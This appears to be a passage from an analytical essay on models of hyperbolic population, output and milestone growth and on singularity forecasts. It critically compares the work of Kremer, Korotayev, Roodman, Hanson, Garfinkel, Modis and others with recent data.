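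When few people can read, 1 − L is close to 1 and the third equation has little effect. Under the other two equations, surplus then rises in proportion to population, so dN/dt = bN², which gives the same hyperbolic growth as Kremer's model. Korotayev and Malkov report that a model of this kind without literacy accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population and output from the year 1 to 1973.

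Dividing the literacy equation by the population equation eliminates surplus and time and shows that literacy rises as population to the power c/a. Growth stops when everyone can read. If a billion people are 10% literate, that happens at a population of 10 billion when a equals c, 7.9 billion when a/c is 0.9, and 12.6 billion when a/c is 1.1. To predict this ceiling, a forecaster would have to know a/c precisely and know that it would stay the same for generations.

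The literacy term doesn't make technology slow down, either. Once population is constant at ten billion, the second equation makes surplus grow exponentially, by about 6% a year if b has the value that Korotayev and Malkov's population curve implies. The economy then keeps doubling at a fixed interval instead of a shrinking one. This model therefore can't by itself produce the long decline in the pace of change that Korotayev forecasts. In a lecture, Korotayev says that the end of hyperbolic population growth should radically change how technology grows, but that the new pattern "is still waiting to be investigated".

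The fuller version of Kremer's model produces a similar turning point without including literacy. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so income rises slowly instead of staying at ȳ. At first, people have more surviving children as they get richer. Above a certain income they have fewer, because schooling costs money and parents lose more in wages for the time they spend on children. Technology then grows faster than population, incomes rise faster, and families shrink further. The model also helps to explain why living standards barely changed for so long. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) reproduces this pattern in a related model, along with the sharp rise in living standards that followed, which took less than two centuries.

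The feedback breaks at the link from technology to population. People can still invent as much as before, but their inventions no longer increase the number of inventors. With a constant population, technology grows exponentially if θ is 1, but its growth rate gradually fades if θ is lower. Population data from before the break can't distinguish these cases, because both produced hyperbolic growth while the link was intact.

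### From population to milestones

Fomin's finding that population grew about 2.8-fold between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, which builds on an observation by Sergey Kapitza, also links population to the milestones. If n is the number of milestones so far, each one multiplies N by 2.8, so

(dN/dt)/N = ln 2.8 × dn/dt.

The natural logarithm of 2.8 is 1.03, so the milestone rate is almost equal to the growth rate of population. In hyperbolic growth that rate is proportional to the population N, which gives dn/dt = kN, so milestones occur more often as population grows. Korotayev finds a correlation of 0.997 between population and Panov's milestone rates, and 0.992 with Grinin's list of technological transitions. He thinks the inventors in Kremer's model explain this link, because Panov mentions major technological breakthroughs in seven of his last eight revolutions.

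Kremer's population estimates can be used to check Fomin's figure of 2.8. From the start of farming to 1950, population grew by factors of about 2.3, 8, 2.4, 2.2, 2.6 and 2.3 between the middle dates of Panov's successive revolutions. The average is close to Fomin's figure, and five of the six factors are similar. The exception, 8, covers the period from the first states to the Iron Age, for which population estimates are very uncertain. But any hyperbola gives similar factors between dates spaced like Panov's, so the similarity doesn't show that the milestones and population growth caused each other. The correlations add little, since an ordinary correlation depends mostly on the largest values, which here are the last two or three.

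Fomin's two equations agree only while growth is hyperbolic. In the first, a milestone occurs each time population grows by a factor of 2.8. Population was about 5.4 billion in 1991, the date of Panov's last milestone, so the next would come at 15 billion. That is far above the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion, so by this equation there will be no further milestone this century. In the second, the rate of milestones depends on the number of people, and ten billion people should produce milestones faster than ever before, at one every 17 to 20 years, depending on whose population curve is used to set k.

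It also covers only the human part of the record. Biological milestones such as the first cells and the first mammals lie on the same curve, but they did not depend on inventors. *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* (Grinin, Markov and Korotayev, 2015) suggests that biological evolution had a comparable feedback, in which a greater variety of species creates more complex communities, which support still more variety. The two phases would then be alike in form, but their feedback would work through different causes, and the model does not explain why the social phase should continue the biological phase's curve towards the same date.

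### Combining old things into new ones

A different approach leaves out inventors and starts from the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything one step away from what already exists. New things come from combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as items are added. Ten items can form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of any size. An eleventh item roughly doubles the number of groups, to 2,047.

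Most combinations are useless, and large ones are harder to make work. Bellina and colleagues therefore give a group of i items the weight pⁱ, where p is between 0 and 1. Adding up all possible groups of M milestones gives a simple growth law:

dM/dt = ν(1 + p)^M,

where ν sets the time scale. Each new milestone multiplies the rate by 1 + p, and the rate follows a simple hyperbola in time. The best fit gives p = 0.67 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 0.84 for Panov's.

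They apply the same idea to other data by changing which things combine.

| Data | What combines | Growth | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones (Modis–Kurzweil) | Earlier milestones, in groups of any size | Hyperbolic rate | 2058 |
| World population | People, in pairs | Hyperbolic | 2084 |
| Economic output | Output with people | Hyperbolic, with exponent 2 | 2048 |
| US patents | Technology codes, in groups of any size | Exponential | None |

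The population model has the weakest justification. It uses pairs because reproduction takes two people, but the number of couples rises in proportion to population, not to its square. Bellina and colleagues also make the curve pass through the 2020 population, decades after growth had stopped being hyperbolic. The curve predicts about 120 million additional people a year, 60% more than the 75 million they give for 2020 to 2023, though they call this good agreement.

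The output figures seem to contain a mistake. The value for 2018 is 3.4 million, labelled as billions of dollars, which would be $3,400 trillion, some thirty times the size of the world economy. The value is probably the sum of the average incomes of the 169 countries in the data, in plain dollars, since dividing it by 169 gives about $20,000.

The patents are the most informative case. The US patent office describes each invention by codes for the technologies it uses, so a patent is in effect a combination of codes. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes. But the number of codes increased only at a steady pace until about 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time, without a singularity. In the milestone model, every new milestone becomes an ingredient for the next, whereas a new patent rarely adds a new code. By 2020, it took about 821 patents to produce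 one. Combination therefore leads to hyperbolic growth only if its results become new ingredients fast enough.

Bellina and colleagues argue against Korotayev that the two similar hyperbolas do not come from one process, because their milestone equation involves groups of every size and their population equation involves only pairs. The conclusion is sound, but different equations don't prove that the processes are different. If each milestone multiplies population by 1 + p, substituting N for (1 + p)^M turns the milestone equation into dN/dt ∝ N², which is Fomin's argument in another form. The equations are compatible with one process or with two, and only evidence about causes could decide between them.

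### Growth in steps

Bellina and colleagues' second objection is that the singularity is a product of approximating growth with a smooth curve. Real milestones and people come in whole numbers. If a model moves forward in fixed steps of, say, a year, each step adds a finite amount to a finite total, so the total stays finite at every date.

This is correct but makes little practical difference. Their own population equation, calculated in yearly steps from 2020, gives roughly 170 billion people in 2084, the singularity date, and tens of trillions by 2090. Shorter steps bring the runaway growth closer to 2084. Population has stayed finite because families became smaller, not because people come in whole numbers.

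For milestones they use a different kind of step, from one event to the next, and forecast new milestones in 2045 and 2065. The second comes after the smooth curve's singularity, which they take as proof that the concept of a singularity doesn't apply. But under their rule each wait is about two thirds as long as the one before. Continuing it gives milestones around 2077 and 2086 and then infinitely many before about 2103, as in Panov's geometric series, so the steps only postpone the singularity. The rule also doesn't fit the past. Run backwards from the 45-year wait after the DNA-to-Sputnik milestone, it gives about 1.4 million years for the first wait on the list, which is actually six billion years.

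### Why the models don't date their own failure

In all these models, growth keeps accelerating as long as what it produces adds to what drives it. Better technology must lead to larger populations, or new inventions must become parts of later ones. In Kremer's model, acceleration can continue even if inventions become harder to make, but not if people have fewer children as they get richer. The feedback could then resume only if something other than population growth supplied the extra inventors, as some people expect AI to do.

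These models do not establish a date for the singularity. Korotayev and Malkov fitted two curves to the same population estimates for the years 1 to 1973. A simple hyperbola gave an R² of 0.999 and a singularity in 2014, while a hyperbola with an exponent of 2 gave an R² of 0.996 and a singularity in 2065. Even a precise t* would not help predict when growth will leave the curve. Bellina and colleagues point out that limits on growth come from outside their equations, so the singularity date has practically no connection with any slowdown.

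In Kremer's model, population leaves the hyperbola when the growth rate required by the curve exceeds the highest rate at which people are willing and able to multiply. On a simple hyperbola, the growth rate is one divided by the years left before t*. Starting from the 1960 population, his fitted line puts t* at about 2023. With a maximum growth rate of 2% a year, the break comes 50 years earlier, in 1973, which is close to what happened. A maximum of 1% would have put the break in 1923, and a maximum of 4% would have put it in 1998. But we know the maximum was about 2% only because growth peaked near that rate. In 1900 the world's population had never grown by as much as 1% a year, and two thousand years of data on the hyperbola gave no indication of where the maximum lay.

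## Testing the models on world economic output

World population stopped following a hyperbolic curve when families became smaller, but people kept getting richer. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, while population rose by only a quarter. Output might therefore have kept accelerating after population stopped accelerating. Whether the historical record supports this depends on whether past growth sped up along one continuous curve or in separate steps, first with farming and then with industry.

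### How economists estimate ancient output

The standard figures come from the British economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated population and income per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820 and many later dates. He used 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries, and put bare subsistence at $400 per person a year.

In 1998 the American economist Bradford De Long extended Maddison's series back to one million BCE. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reconstructs the method in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). From the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with another $1,165 of income per person. De Long assumed this relationship had always held and used it to estimate ancient incomes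 from population growth. He also added a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000, because ordinary statistics undervalue new and better goods.

Roodman rejects both steps. The relationship comes from a period when people were escaping the limits that had kept them near subsistence, so it may not apply to earlier times. It also fit poorly with the estimates Maddison later published for earlier centuries. De Long's method shows income rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison found a slight fall, from $467 to $453. And if goods improved before 1800 too, correcting the figures for only the last two centuries exaggerates the recent acceleration.

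Roodman's own series starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people and an average income of $400, for a total output of $1.6 billion. For dates between Maddison's estimates, he assumes that average income rose and fell with population. As a result, it drops between 1300 and 1400 in his series, although historians think the Black Death left the surviving Europeans better off.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | Output (billions) |
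|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 |
| 1 | 168 | $467 | $78 |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 |

Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, output rises about 460-fold, but income per person rises by only 78%. On a logarithmic scale, population growth accounts for about nine tenths of the increase in output. Testing a growth law on pre-industrial output is therefore mostly a second test of the population estimates.

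Those estimates are weak. One widely used database gives a margin of error of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Published figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is largely because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) quotes the compilers of the most popular source, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who say they only occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

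### Early fits: 2052 and 2005

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) analysed De Long's output figures, world population and several stock market indices. They concluded that population and the economy were both approaching a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

The output data did little to determine that date because there were so few points that many different curves fitted almost equally well. The researchers therefore chose 2040, 2050 and 2060 in advance and found that output matched all three satisfactorily. They also fitted their power law to the *logarithm* of output. This curve is more explosive than an ordinary hyperbola because the logarithm itself becomes infinite at t*.

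Johansen and Sornette got the estimate of 2052 from the population data, after adding waves, which get shorter as t* approaches, to the power law. Without the waves, the best dates were 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index of American shares and 2067 for the S&P index. With them, the best dates were 2056 for population and 2053 for the Dow. But for the Dow, they discarded most of their fits and kept five whose parameters resembled those they had found before stock market crashes, which makes the agreement between the two dates less impressive.

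Johansen and Sornette also extrapolated their curve for the Dow, forecasting that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first passed 36,000 in 2021 and 40,000 in 2024, and it began 2026 below 50,000. The first forecast was only a few years early, but the steep acceleration they predicted after it did not happen. They had warned that the extrapolation would become unreliable closer to the singularity.

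They also knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, some eighty years before their predicted date. They compare this to a spinning coin, which friction stops before it reaches the infinite speed its equations imply, and they take the slowdown as a sign that the transition has begun. This makes the theory hard to refute, because both acceleration and slowdown can count in its favour.

Korotayev and his colleagues fitted a different curve, a quadratic hyperbola, to Maddison's output figures for the years 1 to 1973:

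Y = C/(t* − t)².

In their feedback model, the surplus each person produces rises in step with a hyperbolically growing population, so total output rises with the square of population. The resulting squared hyperbolic curve explains more than 99% of the variation in output and has its singularity in 2005.

Here too, the errors are large despite a high R². A quadratic hyperbola that passes through just two of Roodman's figures, for 1950 and 1973, becomes infinite in 2004, almost the same date. It gives about $4 billion for the year 1, a twentieth of the estimate in his table. This $74 billion error hardly affects an R² calculated in dollars, because output in 1973 was $16 trillion. The date therefore depends mainly on the boom after the Second World War. By 1990 the two-point curve was nearly three times too high, and in 2005, the year after it became infinite, actual world output was $45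 trillion.

### Roodman's model of random growth

Roodman treats actual history as one of many paths that chance could have produced. An epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years also delays everything that depends on the wheel, so a shock keeps affecting growth long after it is over. Ordinary curve fitting ignores this, because it treats each departure from the curve as a separate error. In simplified form, his equation is

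growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks,

where s and B are constants and δ is a small constant loss from depreciation. If B is 0, growth is exponential on average. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster, and without the other two terms the solution would be a power law with exponent 1/B. A B of 1 would give a simple hyperbola and a B of 0.5 Korotayev's quadratic one. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so his curve has nearly the same shape as Korotayev's.

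Starting from actual output in 2019, half the simulated paths become infinite by 2047. The 95% range for this median is 16 years either way. The fitted model puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make a singularity possible but not inevitable. This probability assumes the equation is correct, so it doesn't account for the chance that the equation is wrong.

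The date also changes with the choice of data.

| Data used | B | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| From one million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From one million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |

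Roodman mildly prefers the ten-year figures because booms and recessions in the yearly data may hide the long-run tendency. He leaves out the earliest dates partly because people then may not have had language to spread ideas. When he includes them, the model implies only a 2% chance that humanity would ever take off from its starting point a million years ago.

Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the projected date of the singularity. When Roodman lowered all the figures, the oldest by almost two thirds and the recent ones by very little, the date moved only to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. Extending the series from 2000 to 2019 had a much larger effect, delaying the projected date by 16 years.

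Recent growth has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to one date and used it to predict output at the next. When he used only data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outcomes. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the fit included the start of industrialisation. Since 1990, by contrast, all four observations have been low in the predicted range. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. A statistical test for runs of high or low results rejects the model.

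Roodman's fitted equation, without its random shocks, gives a growth rate for any level of output. The table shows the size of the errors by comparing the equation's rate at the start of each period with the average rate that followed.

| Period | Annual growth from the equation | Actual annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
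| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The equation gives growth of 7.1% for 2019, when actual growth was 2.9%. The International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2023 to 2025 are all a little above 3%. The equation implies that the growth rate rises with output, but it has not done so for about sixty years.

Roodman still hesitates to dismiss the model, because he thinks constant growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In standard economic models, growth is steady only because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If output can feed back into all its own causes, growth almost always speeds up or collapses. Yet income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. Roodman knows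 of no simple theory that explains this, so he can't rule out that steady growth is a temporary departure from a longer acceleration.

He does not expect infinite output. In one of his simulations, economic activity uses up natural resources, and output rises sharply and then crashes to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. This conclusion is more cautious than the date of 2047, but much harder to test.

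### Hanson's three modes of growth

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in 2000 that history consists of a few periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He modelled two million years of output as a sum:

Y = c₁ exp[k₁t] + c₂ exp[k₂t] + c₃ exp[k₃t].

The three terms stand for foraging, farming and industry. The farming and industrial terms start out far too small to notice, but each grows faster than the one before and eventually overtakes it. The growth rate is nearly constant while one term dominates and rises when another takes over. Roodman points out that, taken literally, this means the growth leading to industry was already under way among our ape-like ancestors.

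In Roodman's table, output doubled about every 200,000 years between one million and 10,000 BCE, when everyone lived by foraging. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* gives Hanson's doubling times for later economies, about 900 years under farming and about 15 years since the Second World War. The doubling time therefore fell by a factor of roughly 220 in the first transition and 60 in the second. If another transition shortened it by a similar factor, the world economy would double every one to three months. Hanson suggested a doubling time measured in days.

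That forecast depends on just two transitions, which are too few to predict the next one reliably, and the economy offers no larger sample. Growth in steps also does not rule out a singularity. Roodman notes that if each new mode is much faster than the last and also gives way sooner, the modes could follow one another until growth became infinite.

Growth in the farming period was not clearly constant either. A doubling time of 900 years corresponds to growth of 0.08% a year. In Roodman's series, output grew by 0.005% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, 0.07% over the next five thousand years, 0.04% in the first millennium CE and 0.17% from 1000 to 1500. The growth rate rises over the whole period, as a single curve requires, but so unevenly that a constant rate with large errors in the data could also produce these figures.

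Archaeologists can estimate early population growth independently by using the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a guide to population size. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* finds that populations grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time. These results are evidence against both a sudden rise in the growth rate when farming began and steady acceleration since then. However, studies of European cemeteries and radiocarbon dates do find faster growth after farming arrived.

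### What remains without the doubtful data

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most detailed criticism of the single curve. He found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming to the twentieth century. The growth rate rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

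Garfinkel also tested how much the result depends on the industrial period. He fitted the equation

growth rate of P = aP^b,

where P is population, to data starting in 10,000 BCE, and then added later observations one by one. The exponent b was not significantly above 0 until the data reached about 1750. Without the industrial transition, then, the estimates show no clear link between the size of the population and its growth. This doesn't prove that no link existed, since a weak one would be hard to detect in so few unreliable figures.

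The early acceleration depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. In Roodman's series, output grew by 0.04% a year in the ten thousand years before that date and by 0.08% a year from then until 1500, so growth seems to double. If output in the year 1 was 75% higher, which is within the margin of error for population, growth would have been about 0.045% a year in both periods.

However, Garfinkel concentrates on the claim that the exponent is 1, which is stricter than a singularity requires. Roodman's exponent is only 0.55 and still leads to infinity. Garfinkel has accepted this criticism. His evidence against an exponent of 1 is therefore stronger than his evidence against acceleration in general.

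In his reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano, who had earlier challenged Felten's claim about exponential growth, agrees that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration. But discarding them also removes evidence against a continuous curve, because growth in that period was slower than such a curve predicts. In the remaining data, from 1500 onward, growth rose for more than four centuries, from about 0.2% a year to nearly 5%. Christiano thinks three exponentials fit this gradual rise very badly.

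He also argues that a model with three growth rates and two transitions has more adjustable numbers than a single curve with random shocks, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He adds that people take the idea of separate revolutions seriously mainly because of the same traditional histories whose figures Garfinkel distrusts. Another commenter answered that specific events, such as the adoption of farming, explain sudden changes more concretely than a general feedback between people and ideas.

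Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. That description is fair for the whole period since farming began, but most of the clear evidence comes from the last five hundred years. A single long transition to industry would have produced the same rise.

### Why the data can't settle the question

Roodman's preferred series has 24 dates before 1820, but Maddison supplied separate income estimates for only five of them. The figures for the other 19 combine population estimates with an assumption about income. Neighbouring figures also depend on one another, because compilers often fill gaps by drawing a smooth line between better-known dates. This is part of the reason smooth curves fit the series well.

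The recent data are good but cover only a few decades, and they determine the singularity date. The curves with exponents near 2 show what happens as those decades pass.

| Fit | Data end in | Singularity date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korotayev and colleagues | 1973 | 2005 | 32 |
| Roodman, shortened series | 2000 | 2031 | 31 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 2018 | 2048 | 30 |
| Roodman, preferred series | 2019 | 2047 | 28 |

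The predicted date of the singularity has stayed about thirty years away for nearly half a century. The most recent estimate is from Bellina and colleagues in 2025, though their output figures seem to contain an error. Roodman's paper appeared online again in May 2026, but its estimates date from June 2020.

Steady growth would produce a singularity that retreats like this. On a quadratic hyperbola, the growth rate is 2 divided by the number of years left, so a curve that matches growth of 3% a year has its singularity 67 years ahead, whether it is fitted in 2026 or in 2050. The fitted dates are nearer than that because the curves are also fitted to the years before 1970, when growth accelerated much faster.

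Models that fit the past similarly can give very different forecasts. If growth stays at 3% a year, world output in 2047 will be about 2.3 times its 2019 level. By that year, output has become infinite in half of Roodman's simulated paths. In Hanson's model, growth could continue at its present rate for decades and then become hundreds of times faster within a few years. Recent figures fit steady growth better than hyperbolic growth, but they can't rule out another jump in the growth rate, because growth in the farming period showed little sign of the acceleration that came with industry.

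## Turning point or explosion: the evidence since the 1970s

World population and world output both fell behind the hyperbolas they had been following in the 1970s, decades before those curves would have become infinite. Korotayev expects the overall pace of change to do the same. Other researchers expect the same trend to end in an explosion of technology, or in a transition too unfamiliar to describe. Fifty years of records on invention, research and productivity allow a partial test of these expectations.

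### Three readings of a singularity date

Kurzweil expects technological change to become extremely fast. He calculated the date 2045 from the price of computing, so he could be right even if nothing unusual happens in 2029, the singularity date of Korotayev's hyperbola. But he also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. If so, broad measures of technology should show progress about six times as fast in 2026 as in 2000.

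Big History scholars number the great transitions of the past as "thresholds", with agriculture as the seventh and the modern revolution as the eighth. Akop Nazaretyan, whose criteria Panov used to choose his revolutions, expected a ninth, more profound than either, around the middle of this century, when the hyperbola "turns into a vertical". He wrote that researchers had reached this result almost unanimously. Korotayev objects that Snooks and Kurzweil never extrapolated a hyperbola, and that Panov's calculation gave 2004.

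In *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues divide the history of the universe into two "arms". Evolution slowed down in the first arm. Many events took place in the first three minutes after the Big Bang, but galaxies, stars and planets took far longer to form. Evolution sped up in the second arm, which covers life and civilisation. Its speed can't become infinite, so they conclude that evolution must change its mode, perhaps to a third arm in which it slows down again.

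They also ask how a third arm would connect to the second. A hydrogen atom contains a proton from an earlier stage of evolution, whereas heavy elements need stars to form but don't contain them. Similarly, artificial intelligence might remain part of a larger system that includes people, or it might need people only to get started. This reading is hard to test because it provides no way to recognise the new mode of evolution it predicts.

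Korotayev, Modis, LePoire and Grinchenko all think the date marks the end of acceleration. The camps overlap, however. Korotayev co-wrote the introduction about the two arms with three others, and Panov began to study the slowdown of science and technology soon after calculating his date of 2004. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire call slowdown a reasonable interpretation but acknowledge a continuing debate over whether change will accelerate, slow, flatten or collapse.

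### Korotayev's case for a turn around 1973

Korotayev notes that milestones and population followed similar curves, with singularity dates at most two years apart. Population left its curve in the early 1970s, about half a century before its singularity date, and has since moved towards an S-curve. He argues that the two curves are aspects of one process, because technology and population drove each other, and concludes that the pace of milestones has also begun to slow. He gives 1973 as the turning point for both population and output.

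The claim about population is correct, but "slowing down" can mean that a quantity falls below its hyperbolic trend, that its percentage growth rate falls, or that it grows by a smaller amount each year. Only the last marks an inflection point in the strict sense.

| Kind of slowdown | World population | World output |
|---|---|---|
| Growth falls behind the hyperbola | 1970s | 1970s |
| Percentage growth peaks | 1960s | 1960s to early 1970s |
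| Yearly increase peaks | By the 1990s | Not yet |

In Roodman's figures, world output grew by 4.7% in 1950, adding about $250 billion, and by 2.9% in 2019, adding over $2 trillion. Output fell behind a hyperbola that was due to become infinite in 2005, but any economy with steady growth would also have fallen behind it. The departure from the hyperbola is therefore not evidence that output is following an S-curve.

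The weakest step in Korotayev's argument is the one from population to technology. The timing of the break in population depended on how fast people were willing and able to multiply, and nothing in the argument sets a similar limit on the time between inventions. Without such a limit, the break in population is no basis for dating a break in technology.

A shared mechanism, such as Kremer's idea that more people means more inventors, would make the step more than an analogy. But if the rate of milestones is proportional to the number of people, as Fomin's finding suggests, it should level off at a record high when population does. It would decline only after population began to shrink, which the UN doesn't expect until the 2080s. The mechanism therefore supports an end to acceleration, but not the long decline Korotayev forecasts.

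The milestones provide only one new observation. Korotayev's formula predicts a wait of about 17 years after the 1995 internet milestone. If Modis is right to count AI in 2023 as the next milestone, the wait was 28 years, a larger miss in percentage terms than any on the original list. This supports Korotayev's claim that the curve would fail before 2029. But one long wait isn't enough to tell a general slowdown from a hyperbola with a later singularity. Refitting the curve with AI included moves its singularity to about 2048.

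Korotayev finds further support in Grinchenko, whose separate analysis of milestones gave a singularity in 1981, followed by a slowdown. Korotayev says this agrees very well with his own turning point of 1973. But the two dates measure different things. Grinchenko's is a singularity date, and the equivalent dates in Korotayev's work are 2027 and 2029, more than four decades later.

### Modis's forecasts against the calendar

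Modis predicted a slowdown from the milestones themselves, using his bell-shaped curve for the change each one brings. After the curve's peak, the gaps between milestones lengthen in the same way they had shortened before it. Taking this symmetry literally, Modis concluded in 2012 that the universe would last roughly another 15 billion years, about as long as the period his 28 milestones cover.

The original fit put the peak in the mid-1990s. The table compares its forecasts with those of an exponential fit to the same data and with his 2025 revision. The ranges in the last column come from two versions of his list, one with all 128 events and one with the 56 that appear at least twice in his data.

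| Milestone after the internet | Exponential, original list | Bell-shaped curve, original list | Bell-shaped curve, 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI, already counted) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |

As the dates predicted by the exponential trend passed, Modis pointed out that nothing comparable to the internet had appeared. In his twenty-year update, he counted three missing milestones and suggested that the milestone due in 2033 could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he raised the count to five and concluded that his original forecast remained valid.

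The following year, Modis counted AI as a milestone of 2023, ten years earlier than his bell-shaped curve had predicted. The curve had put the next milestone 38 years after the internet, compared with the 45-year gap before the internet. The actual gap was 28 years, so change by his measure was faster than the curve had predicted.

No wait on the revised list is longer than the one before it. The last five are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The evidence for a coming decline is that the waits have recently shrunk by smaller proportions. Over the whole list, each wait averages about 45% of the previous one, but the last two are 100% and 61%. Similar pauses happened earlier, such as when a wait of 928 years followed one of 1,121, and the waits then shrank quickly again.

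His new forecast will take a long time to test. A milestone in 2050–2052 would come 27 to 29 years after the AI milestone, almost the same as the previous gap. On his curve, the first clearly longer gap ends between 2085 and 2092. A next milestone in 2051 would therefore fit either a peak or a steady pace, though one in 2040 would count against the forecast.

Modis also compares his curve with the number of people added to the world each year. In his fit, this number peaks in 1997, 23 to 25 years before complexity does, and he notes that this is about how long a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. He accepts that the match doesn't prove causation. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the falling half of the complexity curve is a forecast, and any two bell-shaped curves with similar widths will line up if one is shifted by the right number of years.

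### After the inflection point

In a passage quoted by Korotayev, David LePoire, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, attributes a slowdown to rising energy costs and limited resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physical science, and the growing cost of looking after the environment. He stresses that change would continue. At the midpoint of an S-curve, only half the discoveries have been made, so he expects three more phases to follow the first three (life, humans and civilisation). That number depends on the curve being symmetrical, which data from before the midpoint can't establish.

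In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire gives the history of fundamental physics as an example. He groups discoveries since the late sixteenth century into topics, each of which follows an S-curve. Gravitation, mechanics and waves developed slowly, while relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics developed fastest, in the early to middle twentieth century. Together the topics form a larger S-curve. But LePoire notes that before these new theories overturned their assumptions, physicists had expected discoveries to end. About 95% of the mass and energy in the universe is still unidentified, so new theories could end the current slowdown too.

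He thinks a slowdown could be good for society. Rapid change makes skills obsolete, encourages companies to release products before testing them properly, and leaves institutions little time to respond. The dragon's tail in his title refers to early nuclear experiments in which physicists brought two pieces of plutonium as close together as they dared, and two accidents released lethal radiation. He thinks society may be running a similar experiment with the speed of change, and that the available energy may determine how close a civilisation gets to its singularity before slowing down.

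### Direct measurements of innovation

Several researchers have measured innovation without the milestones. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, counted about 7,200 events in a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he found that innovations per person peaked in 1873. By the time he wrote, the rate was about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. He expected the rate to fall to its early medieval level by 2024.

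The futurist John Smart objected that such a list contains the innovations people notice, while more and more innovation happens unseen inside machines. A new car may look much like an old one although engineers have improved hundreds of its parts. Dividing by population also affects the result, because world population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2000. Even if the number of innovations a year had stayed constant, the number per person would have fallen by more than three quarters.

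Huebner's second measure, American patents per person, fell after a peak in 1915 but has since passed that peak. The patent office granted about 43,000 patents in 1915, or 430 per million Americans. In 2019 it granted about 167,000 to inventors in the United States alone, or 510 per million. The rise shows that it was premature to infer a permanent decline from patents, though it doesn't prove that invention has recovered, because companies now have more legal and commercial reasons to patent small improvements.

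Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared results with the effort behind them in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the source of the 13-year halving time that Fisher and Severini discuss. They define research productivity by the equation

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers gives an estimate of the number of researchers. In the United States, this number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen somewhat, so research productivity has dropped by a factor of about 41. Keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

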